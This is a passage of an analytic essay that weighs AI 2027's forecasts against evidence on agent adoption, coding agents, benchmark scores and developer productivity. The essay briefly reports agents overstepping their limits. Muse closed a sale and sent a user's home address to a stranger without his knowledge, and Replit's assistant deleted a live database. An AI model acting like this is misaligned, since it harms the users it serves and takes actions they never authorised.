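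The gap in ability matters more when checking costs more. As a rough illustration, suppose the index scores were success rates of 50% for V4 Flash and 60% for Fable 5. V4 Flash would be cheaper per finished task as long as checking an attempt cost less than about $13.60, or just under seven minutes of the engineer's time at $120 an hour. If checking took longer, Fable 5 would be cheaper.

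## How many people and companies use agents

*AI 2027* forecast that in mid-2025 personal agents would "struggle to get widespread usage", while many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work. The scenario gave no number for either claim, and "usage" can mean several different things.

### What widespread usage can mean

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
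| Tried once | Downloads, new accounts or first requests | Advertising can raise it even if few people find the product useful |
| Used weekly | People who use the agent at least once a week | One trivial request counts as much as fifty serious ones |
| Paid for | Subscriptions or company licences | The buyer may want something else in the same plan |
| Share of real tasks | The portion of all errands or office tasks that agents do | Few companies publish it |
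| Built into routine | Regular work that a company has reorganised around agents | Managers may describe a trial in the same words |

A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). On the same day it opened its Dots agents to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan. The number of people paying for a plan with a personal agent probably rose by millions overnight, before most of them had used one. Meta's Muse is free for most purposes, so it would have few paying users however popular it became.

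Counts of company licences can mislead in the same way. A reader who commented on Marcus's 2025 essay had access to ChatGPT agent through their employer's paid OpenAI enterprise plan. When they tried it on their own job, it returned a mangled report with outdated information and gibberish footnotes. The employer counts as a paying customer, but the agent was far from becoming part of the reader's work.

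The share of real tasks that agents do is usually much smaller than the share of people who use them. If 1% of adults use an agent each week and each gives it a tenth of their errands, agents do about 0.1% of all errands.

### Personal agents in 2025

ChatGPT agent had a better chance than most personal agents of reaching ordinary people in 2025, because OpenAI put it inside a product they already used. According to The Information, it peaked at four million weekly users around its July launch, about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly. Within months, it had fewer than one million weekly users, less than 3% of subscribers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*.

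OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, and it missed that goal. The 11% peak is compatible with this because it was a share of subscribers, not of all weekly users. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in August 2025, most of them on the free plan, which did not include the agent. Even if every subscriber had used the agent every week, that would have been only about 5% of weekly users. Either OpenAI planned to offer the agent to free users, or the goal covered only subscribers and the agent met it only briefly.

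A small independent sign of low use comes from people who answer online surveys for money, repetitive work that they have good reason to hand over to an agent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey-takers who use AI, collected most of its data in July and August 2025 and reports that its researchers did not believe any participant had used a browser agent. They noted that usage limits and subscription prices made agents less profitable for this work than asking a chatbot directly. They only inspected the answers, so they could have missed a few cases.

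In the available research, the early adopters of browser agents were mostly people who already spent their working day at a computer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sums up earlier research on Perplexity's Comet, which found that people in knowledge-intensive occupations accounted for most of the agent's use. Use of Comet, ChatGPT and Claude is also higher in countries with higher income per person. Most of this research covers American platforms, so it offers little evidence about China.

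Even people who were comfortable with chatbots found agents confusing. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched 31 people use Operator or Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup. Each attempted two tasks in an hour-long session while thinking aloud. Most used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. They were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often did not match their expectations. The researchers recruited them through social media and a website for paid studies, so the general public would probably have had more trouble.

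### Personal agents in 2026

Muse spread much faster than the agents of 2025. On 21 October, when Muse had been available for six weeks, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The number is plausible, since Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, estimated that Muse had 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of launch (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*). Only 11 other apps had reached ten million that quickly.

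Far fewer people used Muse every week. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from the first weeks, when more than three million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than four million used it in some way. The others may have only read or approved what Muse brought them. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse kept 30% of its US users after seven days, and 30% of ten million is also about three million. These figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that around three in ten people who signed up kept using Muse, at least for a while.

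Muse therefore had about as many weekly users soon after launch as ChatGPT agent had at its peak. ChatGPT agent then lost three-quarters of its users, and the early figures can't show whether Muse has avoided the same fall. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reported on 4 December that Muse had stayed near the top of Apple's and Google's download charts for three months. That is encouraging for Meta, but downloads count new users, and an app can gain new users while losing old ones.

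Meta also spent heavily on advertising Muse, which Sensor Tower estimated took 23% of the company's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. A free app advertised that much will attract many people who are merely curious, so the sign-ups are weaker evidence of demand than they look. OpenAI, by contrast, offered ChatGPT agent only to paying customers.

Agent use is still small compared with that of other AI products. Four million weekly users is about 1% of the roughly 380 million people in the US and Canada. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, about 300 times as many.

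Agents also handle very little consumer spending. Meta says shopping is the most common use of Muse. Yet AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday, the busy shopping day in late November, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. Many people probably let an agent find a product and then paid for it themselves, so agents may have influenced more purchases than this figure reflects.

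DataDome, which protects websites from unwanted automated traffic, found that agents' visits to retailers on the same day were up 47%, compared with 28% for human shoppers. If agents had made up 1% of visits before, their share would have risen to only about 1.15%. Some of those agents were probably only checking prices, since users can have an agent watch a price for weeks.

### What users like and what worries them

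People who praise their agents tend to describe chores they had been neglecting, such as the online returns that Megan Roszak described to CBS News. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston whom NPR interviewed, asked Muse only to clear out old emails. The agent noticed that he had paid about $70 for shirts that had since gone on sale and suggested asking the shop for the difference. When the shop refused, Muse drafted a request for a one-time exception, and Lindsey received $54.11. He later had Muse phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate another down, which saves him about $500 a year.

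Lindsey could have asked for the refund without an agent, but he said he "never would have thought of it". Journalists tend to interview people with good stories, so press interviews can't show how often Muse finds money like this. But they help explain why someone might keep using an agent that is often wrong, since a failed refund request does very little harm.

Doubts in the same coverage are mostly about access to personal information. Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, who is wary of Muse and Dots, told CBS News that the leading companies had rushed such agents to market without enough security. He advises people to be careful about what they share.

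Agents have already caused problems for some users. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. An approval step for purchases would not have prevented this, because no purchase took place.

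Banks have begun to shift the risk onto customers. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, changed its terms so that customers who give their login details to an AI agent are solely responsible for what it does. This gives people a sensible reason to keep an agent away from their main account. Lindsey connected a credit card to Muse but not his bank account, and he keeps sensitive messages in a separate email account that the agent can't read.

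### How many companies use agents

In June and July 2025, the period that the forecast for companies covered, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people about AI at their organisations. In its report *The State of AI*, 23% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it had begun to experiment with them. For any single business function, no more than 10% said their organisation was scaling up agents.

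About six in ten organisations were therefore doing something with agents, which is enough to count as "many companies" on a loose reading. Fewer than 23% must have built agents into their routine, because scaling up comes before regular use. The survey may also overstate use, because it relied on one person's account of each organisation and vendors were selling older chatbots and automation software as agents, which the research firm Gartner calls "agent washing".

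Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. The deadline is still a year away. Both Gartner and *AI 2027* could be right, since Gartner's forecast is about projects and the scenario's is about companies. A company that starts three projects, each with an independent 40% chance of cancellation, has a 94% chance of keeping at least one.

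The agents that companies put to work in 2025 had little independence, and companies fitted them into their work partly by giving them short jobs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases through interviews. It found that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and that reliability was the biggest difficulty in building them.

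Sherwin Wu, who led engineering for the part of OpenAI that sells its models to developers, said in August 2025 that agents had not "really lived up to their promise" and that his own daily work did not feel very different with them. *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* (Goldman, 2025) reported the remark from a conference in Berkeley, where several speakers pointed to narrow successes in areas such as coding. Newport concluded at the end of the year that no other kind of work had gained an equivalent of the coding agents. By then it was clear that the material change in companies' output that Altman had hoped for in 2025 had not happened, though the scenario's weaker claim had held up.

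Much larger numbers appeared in 2026. OpenAI said in July that ten million people a week used Codex, its coding agent, or ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this is the company's own estimate of users, not a count of paying customers or company licences. Codex alone had passed five million weekly users at the end of May, and it went from about six million on 12 July to roughly eight million a few days later. Companies do not reorganise their work that fast, so many of the new users were probably just trying the product out.

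OpenAI originally built Codex for software work, but more than a million people used it for other work. Software came first because the results are valuable and comparatively easy to check, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex usage data. The study compares individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Individuals often integrate the agent only partly into their work. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like and share tips with one another, so their usage is a guide to how people use agents when the usual obstacles are small.

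That guide is limited because people who build an agent are unusually willing to use it. Even so, the comparison suggests that limited access, cost and a lack of know-how hold companies back, as well as the agents' limited skill. Adoption also varies by job role, so a company can use agents heavily in one department and hardly at all in another.

Agents still needed supervision in 2026. Sandle (2026) wrote in *The rise of AI agents* in September that businesses were already seeing measurable productivity gains from using agents for research, scheduling, document handling and automating routine processes, but that practical problems still limited how much agents could do alone. *AI 2027* was broadly right about companies, which started using flawed agents in 2025 instead of waiting for Aschenbrenner's independent remote worker, though most began with trials or narrow tasks under close supervision.

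### Why people were slow to use personal agents

Any explanation of the slow growth in personal use should fit two cases. Four million subscribers used ChatGPT agent in one week, but most of them soon stopped. About a year later, Muse gained ten million accounts.

Marcus and Newport blame unreliability. Marcus quoted an AI enthusiast who, in the summer of 2025, could not find a task that matched ChatGPT agent's limited abilities and asked whether anyone used it. Newport describes the agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. People who had experiences like these would naturally stop using the agent. The Decoder also lists reliability among the product's problems, along with speed and security.

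Unreliability alone does not keep people away from AI products, however. Chatbots also make mistakes, yet they had hundreds of millions of users by 2025, and coding agents found a market while they still failed often. Marcus partly answers this by arguing that errors add up over the many steps of an errand, whereas a chatbot's user can often ignore a bad reply. He still expects agents to become some of the greatest time-savers ever, and doubts only that language models are the right basis for them.

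Lee offered a different explanation in June 2025, after his failed grocery order. He expected companies to fix the agents' mistakes but did not expect agents to take off even then. Websites already let people see products and choose among them, so he thought most users would find an agent a clumsy extra layer with no obvious benefit. This fits the complaint The Decoder reported, that subscribers could not work out what ChatGPT agent was for or did not know it existed.

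Lee's explanation overlaps with the unreliability explanation, because people have to check an unreliable agent's work, which uses up the time saved. But if unreliability were the whole problem, people would start handing over ordinary website errands once agents made fewer mistakes. On Lee's view, even a flawless agent would be of little use for a grocery order that takes four minutes by hand.

Distrust is a third possibility. NPR, citing a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, reports that shoppers are growing more comfortable with agents but that their trust falls sharply at checkout. Their caution is reasonable. Marcus cites a large security test in which attackers got past even the best-defended system 1.45% of the time, which is a high rate for software with access to a bank account.

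Distrust explains the history of ChatGPT agent less well. Four million subscribers a week tried it before most of them left, and distrustful people would have refused to try it. In 2026, ten million people opened accounts for an agent made by Meta, which has faced several court cases over its handling of personal data. Distrust seems to affect which tasks people hand over more than whether they use an agent at all. Lindsey's separate email account and the low share of Black Friday payments both fit this.

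Some websites, including Amazon, also made agents less useful by blocking them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products and their safety measures, notes that the internet company Cloudflare caught Perplexity using disguised programs to get around such blocks. People who could not use an agent at their usual shop had good reason to give up on it. But blocking was still common when Muse launched, so it can't explain why Muse attracted so many more people. Blocking probably does more to limit how many purchases agents complete.

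The 2026 evidence favours Lee's explanation, with one important change. Agents are still a poor substitute for a website that people can use quickly. People have instead used them for chores they would otherwise have skipped, where the time the task takes by hand hardly matters. An agent is worth using for such a chore if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the result exceeds the value of the user's time.

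If Lindsey spent 20 minutes on his refund and values his time at $30 an hour, the attempt cost him $10. At that cost, trying for a $54 refund is worthwhile if it works more than about 19% of the time. An agent with that success rate would be useless for groceries. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is true of a refused refund but not of a home address sent to a stranger.

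Many subscribers did not know what to ask ChatGPT agent to do, and it needed instructions to start. Muse also dealt with this problem, since it can suggest tasks nobody has requested. One such suggestion led to Lindsey's refund.

The evidence is not conclusive, because Muse, unlike ChatGPT agent, was free and heavily advertised, and its models were about a year newer. Dots could help to separate these causes because, like Muse, they look for useful work without being asked, but OpenAI sells them as part of a subscription. If Plus subscribers are still using Dots in large numbers next spring, price and advertising will look less important. If use collapses as it did for ChatGPT agent, Muse's early success will look more like the result of Meta's large advertising budget.

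### Whether agents struggled to get widespread usage

The forecast for mid-2025 was correct. ChatGPT agent, the best-placed personal agent, reached four million weekly users, about half of one percent of the people using ChatGPT, and lost most of them within months. OpenAI had aimed for many more. The forecast was fairly safe, but it was more accurate than company leaders' expectations.

By late 2026 personal agents no longer struggled to attract people, since Muse reached ten million accounts in six weeks, but they still struggled to get widespread use. About 1% of people in the US and Canada used Muse in a given week soon after its launch, and AI handled less than 1% of Black Friday payments. *AI 2027* gave no date for personal agents to become widespread, so these figures do not contradict it.

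## Coding and research agents

In the autumn of 2025, coding agents were becoming a large business while most of ChatGPT agent's users were leaving it. *AI 2027* had forecast both. It also expected research agents to advance, but the evidence of progress is much stronger for coding agents.

### Why software came first

Programmers routinely write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A mature project may have thousands of them, and they often finish within minutes. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error messages and try again before a person looks at its work. Operator had no such test for Timothy Lee's grocery order, so when it left out the pineapple, Lee had to find the mistake by reading through the basket.

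Tests also make it easier to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This requires a judgement on every attempt, which tests provide with almost no effort. Companies also have plenty of coding examples to train on, whereas people rarely publish step-by-step records of tasks such as booking a hotel. GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, hosts millions of projects, often with bug reports alongside the fixes.

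Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo. Programmers save earlier versions of their work with version control software, so they can reverse a bad change, and a change normally reaches customers only after a colleague approves it. These safeguards don't protect everything an agent can change. In 2025, Replit's assistant deleted a database of live data, and restoring an earlier version of the code would not bring the data back.

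The early users were also experts. Respondents to a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 had been programming for 12 years on average (METR, 2026). People with that experience can describe a problem precisely and often recognise a bad solution quickly. AI companies employ many of them, so the companies could test their own coding agents every day and had a direct interest in improving them.

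These advantages are greatest for small problems with clear goals. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, are "clean" and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Scores on coding tests can therefore overstate how useful an agent would be in a large, old project.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reproduce a real bug report about a function that splits text into sentences. When a programmer gave it "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark. A coding agent would deal with the report roughly like this:

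1. The developer opens the agent in the project's folder and pastes in the bug report, perhaps adding that ordinary sentences must still split as before.
2. The agent searches the files for the function's name, then reads the code and its existing tests.
3. It runs the function on the birthday greeting to confirm that the bug exists.
4. It edits the code so that a row of punctuation marks counts as one ending, and adds a test containing the greeting.
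5. It runs all the tests. Suppose an old one now fails, because the new rule breaks a sentence wherever a writer uses three dots as a pause. The agent reads the error message, corrects the rule and runs the tests again.
6. When every test passes, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that another developer reviews before it becomes part of the project.

The agent may go through several rounds of editing and testing without further instructions. The developer can do other work in the meantime, but somebody still has to read the result. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is clear or handles cases nobody thought to test.

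A developer who submitted a bug to the study expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The study randomly assigned the task to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes. The developer was an expert on the project, yet the estimate was 2.5 times the actual time, which is a good reason to be careful with people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

### What a research agent does in half an hour

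A research agent works in a similar loop but searches instead of editing. Suppose a user asks which European countries subsidise heat pumps and how much they pay. The agent breaks the question into parts, perhaps one for each country, and writes search queries. It opens the most promising pages and records amounts and dates. If it finds that a scheme closed last year, it searches for a successor. After reading perhaps dozens of pages, it writes a report with links to its sources.

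OpenAI's Deep Research could already do the half-hour search when *AI 2027* came out, so that part of the scenario described a product people could buy. The claim that research agents were starting to transform their profession was riskier and is hard to confirm. Research agents have no equivalent of the tests in a software project. A report that misses a country still looks complete, and users can't easily spot a wrong subsidy without opening the link. This may be why, in the Technology Policy Institute's trial, agents managed about half of the simple research tasks but never found all the available data files.

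METR's survey included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, but it targeted people who program. Their answers combine the effects of coding agents, chatbots and search, so they can't show how much research agents changed work in fields such as history or market analysis.

### Whether agents worked like employees

*AI 2027* forecast that the AIs of 2025 would "function more like employees", taking instructions through Slack or Teams and sometimes saving hours or even days. In its review, the AI Futures Project judged this "fairly accurate" because people used agents with increasing independence, but conceded that use through Slack or Teams was not especially common.

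The agents' independence matters more than the use of Slack. By late 2025, some developers were messaging an agent and going back to their own work, treating it more like a colleague than a tool. In METR (2026), a follow-up to the Becker study, participants reported that they often worked on an unrelated task while waiting for an agent, which made it hard to record how long each task had taken.

One developer in the follow-up admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. Eighteen hours is more than two working days, so at least one experienced developer believed that the largest savings in the forecast were real. The forecast was that savings would "sometimes" be this large, so a few such cases are enough to make it true, even if the average saving was small.

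Agents resemble employees less in the quality of their work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two strongest public models, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Those tasks go beyond software, so an agent might still meet the standard for programming alone. The result suggests that agents came to resemble employees in how people gave them work sooner than in how reliable their work was.

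The AI Futures Project also thought coding agents were possibly "slightly more reliable than we expected" in 2025. It gave no measurement to support this, but the growth in paying customers is consistent with it.

### Revenue as a sign of use

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. By 2 September, the company was reporting more than $500 million in run-rate revenue from it, and usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Companies typically calculate run-rate revenue by multiplying the most recent month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so Claude Code was earning roughly $42 million a month.

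In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. The number of weekly users had also doubled since 1 January, so most of the growth probably came from new users rather than higher spending by existing ones. Revenue of $2.5 billion a year is equivalent to about a million subscriptions at $200 a month.

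METR estimated in February that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, ranging from one corrected word to a new feature, so the figure is a better measure of how widely the agent was used than of how much useful work it did.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May, and passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) named Claude Code as one of the main contributors to this growth. The totals also include chat subscriptions and sales to other software companies, so they are only a rough guide to coding revenue.

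These run rates seem sound, although a run rate can mislead if a company picks a good month. The monthly sales they imply add up to about the actual revenue in Anthropic's stock market filing, which was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

AI companies' revenue grew faster than people who follow AI closely expected. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test, expecting 88% when the best agent reached 80.9%.

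### The missed score on SWE-bench Verified

The AI Futures Project forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Each problem in the benchmark begins with a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes two sets of tests it has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the change has not broken anything else.

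OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each problem, and 500 were kept.

By its own account, the AI Futures Project clearly missed the target. The best score it cited was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, scored 74.9%, which barely changes the result. The size of the miss depends on the starting point and on whether parallel attempts count. Commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* listed several reasonable choices, and the table shows how much of the forecast improvement occurred under each.

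| Starting score | Best score by end of August 2025 | Points gained | Points forecast | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, top of the public leaderboard, one attempt | 74.9% | 9.9 | 20 | 50% |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel attempts | 80.2% | 9.9 | 14.7 | 67% |
| 72%, the AI Futures Project's own starting point | 74.5% | 2.5 | 13 | 19% |

The 72% probably refers to o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project's own choice is therefore the least favorable to its forecast. The fairest comparisons, which use the same kind of score at the start and end, suggest that between half and two-thirds of the expected improvement arrived on time. Parallel attempts are also easier to justify in coding than on errands, since an agent can discard a bad fix before anyone uses it.

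The forecast still looked sound at the end of May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in a single attempt, almost exactly on the straight line through the scores of Anthropic's earlier Sonnet models. Progress then slowed, and the strongest models in August scored only about two points higher.

Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the slowdown. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. In one problem, an agent had to add support for type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects) to a diagram tool. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used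 a different name would fail. Other tests checked requirements missing from the description. The original fix for one mathematics library dealt with three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the test. If they were all impossible, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, just below the 85% forecast. Epoch AI doubts the ceiling was that low. It cites separate analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and in its own runs at least one model had solved 87% of the problems.

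Both could be right, because a model can solve a flawed problem if it has memorized the answer. SWE-bench uses public projects, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such an option in a later version. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems.

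Because memorised answers raise scores and unfair tests lower them, the published scores could have been too high or too low. Neither problem fully explains the missed forecast for summer 2025, since a score of 75% was well below even the lower estimate of the ceiling. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers.

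### Whether coding agents make developers faster

Agents were forecast to save time, but sales figures can't show whether they did. Becker and colleagues tested this between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. The tasks averaged two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

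Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and AI researchers had predicted a time saving of nearly 40%.

The study tested AI in conditions where it was unlikely to help much. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, programmers using AI built a simple web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues stressed that their result did not rule out benefits from AI in other settings or from later models. It did show that developers can believe they are working faster when they are actually slower, so their own reports are weak evidence of their speed.

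METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, or worked about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less time. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Many refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. It thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, but it cannot tell from the data by how much.

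Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported much larger gains. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employer, depending on the wording of the question. The speed estimate is higher because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needed one.

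Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. The median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding that it slowed developers down. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

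The most dramatic figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) estimates the effect on a researcher's total output. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding and AI does nothing for the rest of their work, then in a standard economic model, multiplying the amount of code by M multiplies their output by M^β. With M at 8 and β at one half, output is multiplied by about 2.8.

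The estimate falls if the new code is longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to about 4.4-fold, and output roughly doubles. Researchers may also be writing code of little value because writing it has become so easy. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree, and the method assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Anthropic's staff also have unusually good access to AI, so other companies would probably gain less.

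*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary companies. It uses records on about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, collected by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The study compares firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all, assuming the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. After adopting agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Older coding assistants, which mostly suggest the next few lines, had much smaller effects.

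Chen and Stratton found a small increase in the number of tasks and whole projects that firms completed, but it could be due to chance. They can rule out a rise of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden a real gain, but the average task did not seem to get bigger.

Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, which became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a feature takes five hours to write and five hours to review, test and discuss. If an agent halves the writing time, the feature takes seven and a half hours, a saving of 25%. If the agent's code also needs two extra hours of review, the saving shrinks to 5%.

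These firms include many engineers who seldom used the agents, and the data end before the stronger models of mid-2026. More recent evidence suggests that newer models help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working alone, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

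Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead weighed much of this evidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), focusing on software engineers at the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made these engineers twice as fast at coding, with METR's figure of 1.04 times as something like a lower limit. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff had put the speedup at a factor of four. A doubling is plausible for coding by expert users, but a whole firm probably gains much less until it can review code faster.

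### The coding claims for 2026

*AI 2027* forecast that by the end of April 2026, Agent-1 would solve "well-specified coding problems extremely quickly". A problem is well specified when its description settles which solutions are correct. In MirrorCode, a demanding example built by METR and Epoch AI, an agent must rebuild an existing program by itself. The original serves as the specification because the copy must behave the same way. In April, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 453* that AI could rebuild programs with thousands of lines of code. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the company did not build the test.

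In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. However, it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which metrics and information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

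In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The MirrorCode result and METR's tests suggest that the forecast about well-specified problems has broadly come true, and the weaknesses METR found are close to those of Agent-1, which needed careful management. By April, the AI Futures Project thought that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and had improved faster over the previous few months than it expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

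The scenario makes a bolder claim for late 2026, that AIs "can do everything taught by a CS degree". Much of a computer science degree consists of well-specified exercises, such as writing a sorting program, designing a small database or proving that a method always gives the right answer. Agents that can rebuild software of several thousand lines should be able to do nearly all of these. Degrees also include group projects, in which students must work out what a client wants and defend their design. Agents would lose marks there for the misread instructions and poor choices that METR observed. The claim is probably true of the exercises and exams, but doubtful for the rest.

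Doing everything taught in a degree is also different from doing a graduate's job, as Epoch AI's test with its own work tasks shows. The scenario nevertheless links the two by forecasting turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers by late 2026. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. Their data end in March 2026 and don't separate junior engineers from senior ones, so a firm could have stopped hiring graduates without affecting these totals much.

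In the scenario, people who can manage and check teams of AIs also earn a great deal. Firms have a reason to pay for that skill because code review is a bottleneck, and an engineer who reviews an agent's work quickly and well can turn the extra code into finished products.

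## Long tasks and the more capable agents forecast for 2026

A week of human work can be easy for an agent if it consists of many short, unrelated jobs. Long tasks whose steps depend on one another are harder. *AI 2027* forecast that Agent-1, though more capable and reliable than earlier models, would be bad at "even simple long-horizon tasks", such as beating an unfamiliar video game, but would thrive under careful management.

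### What makes a task long

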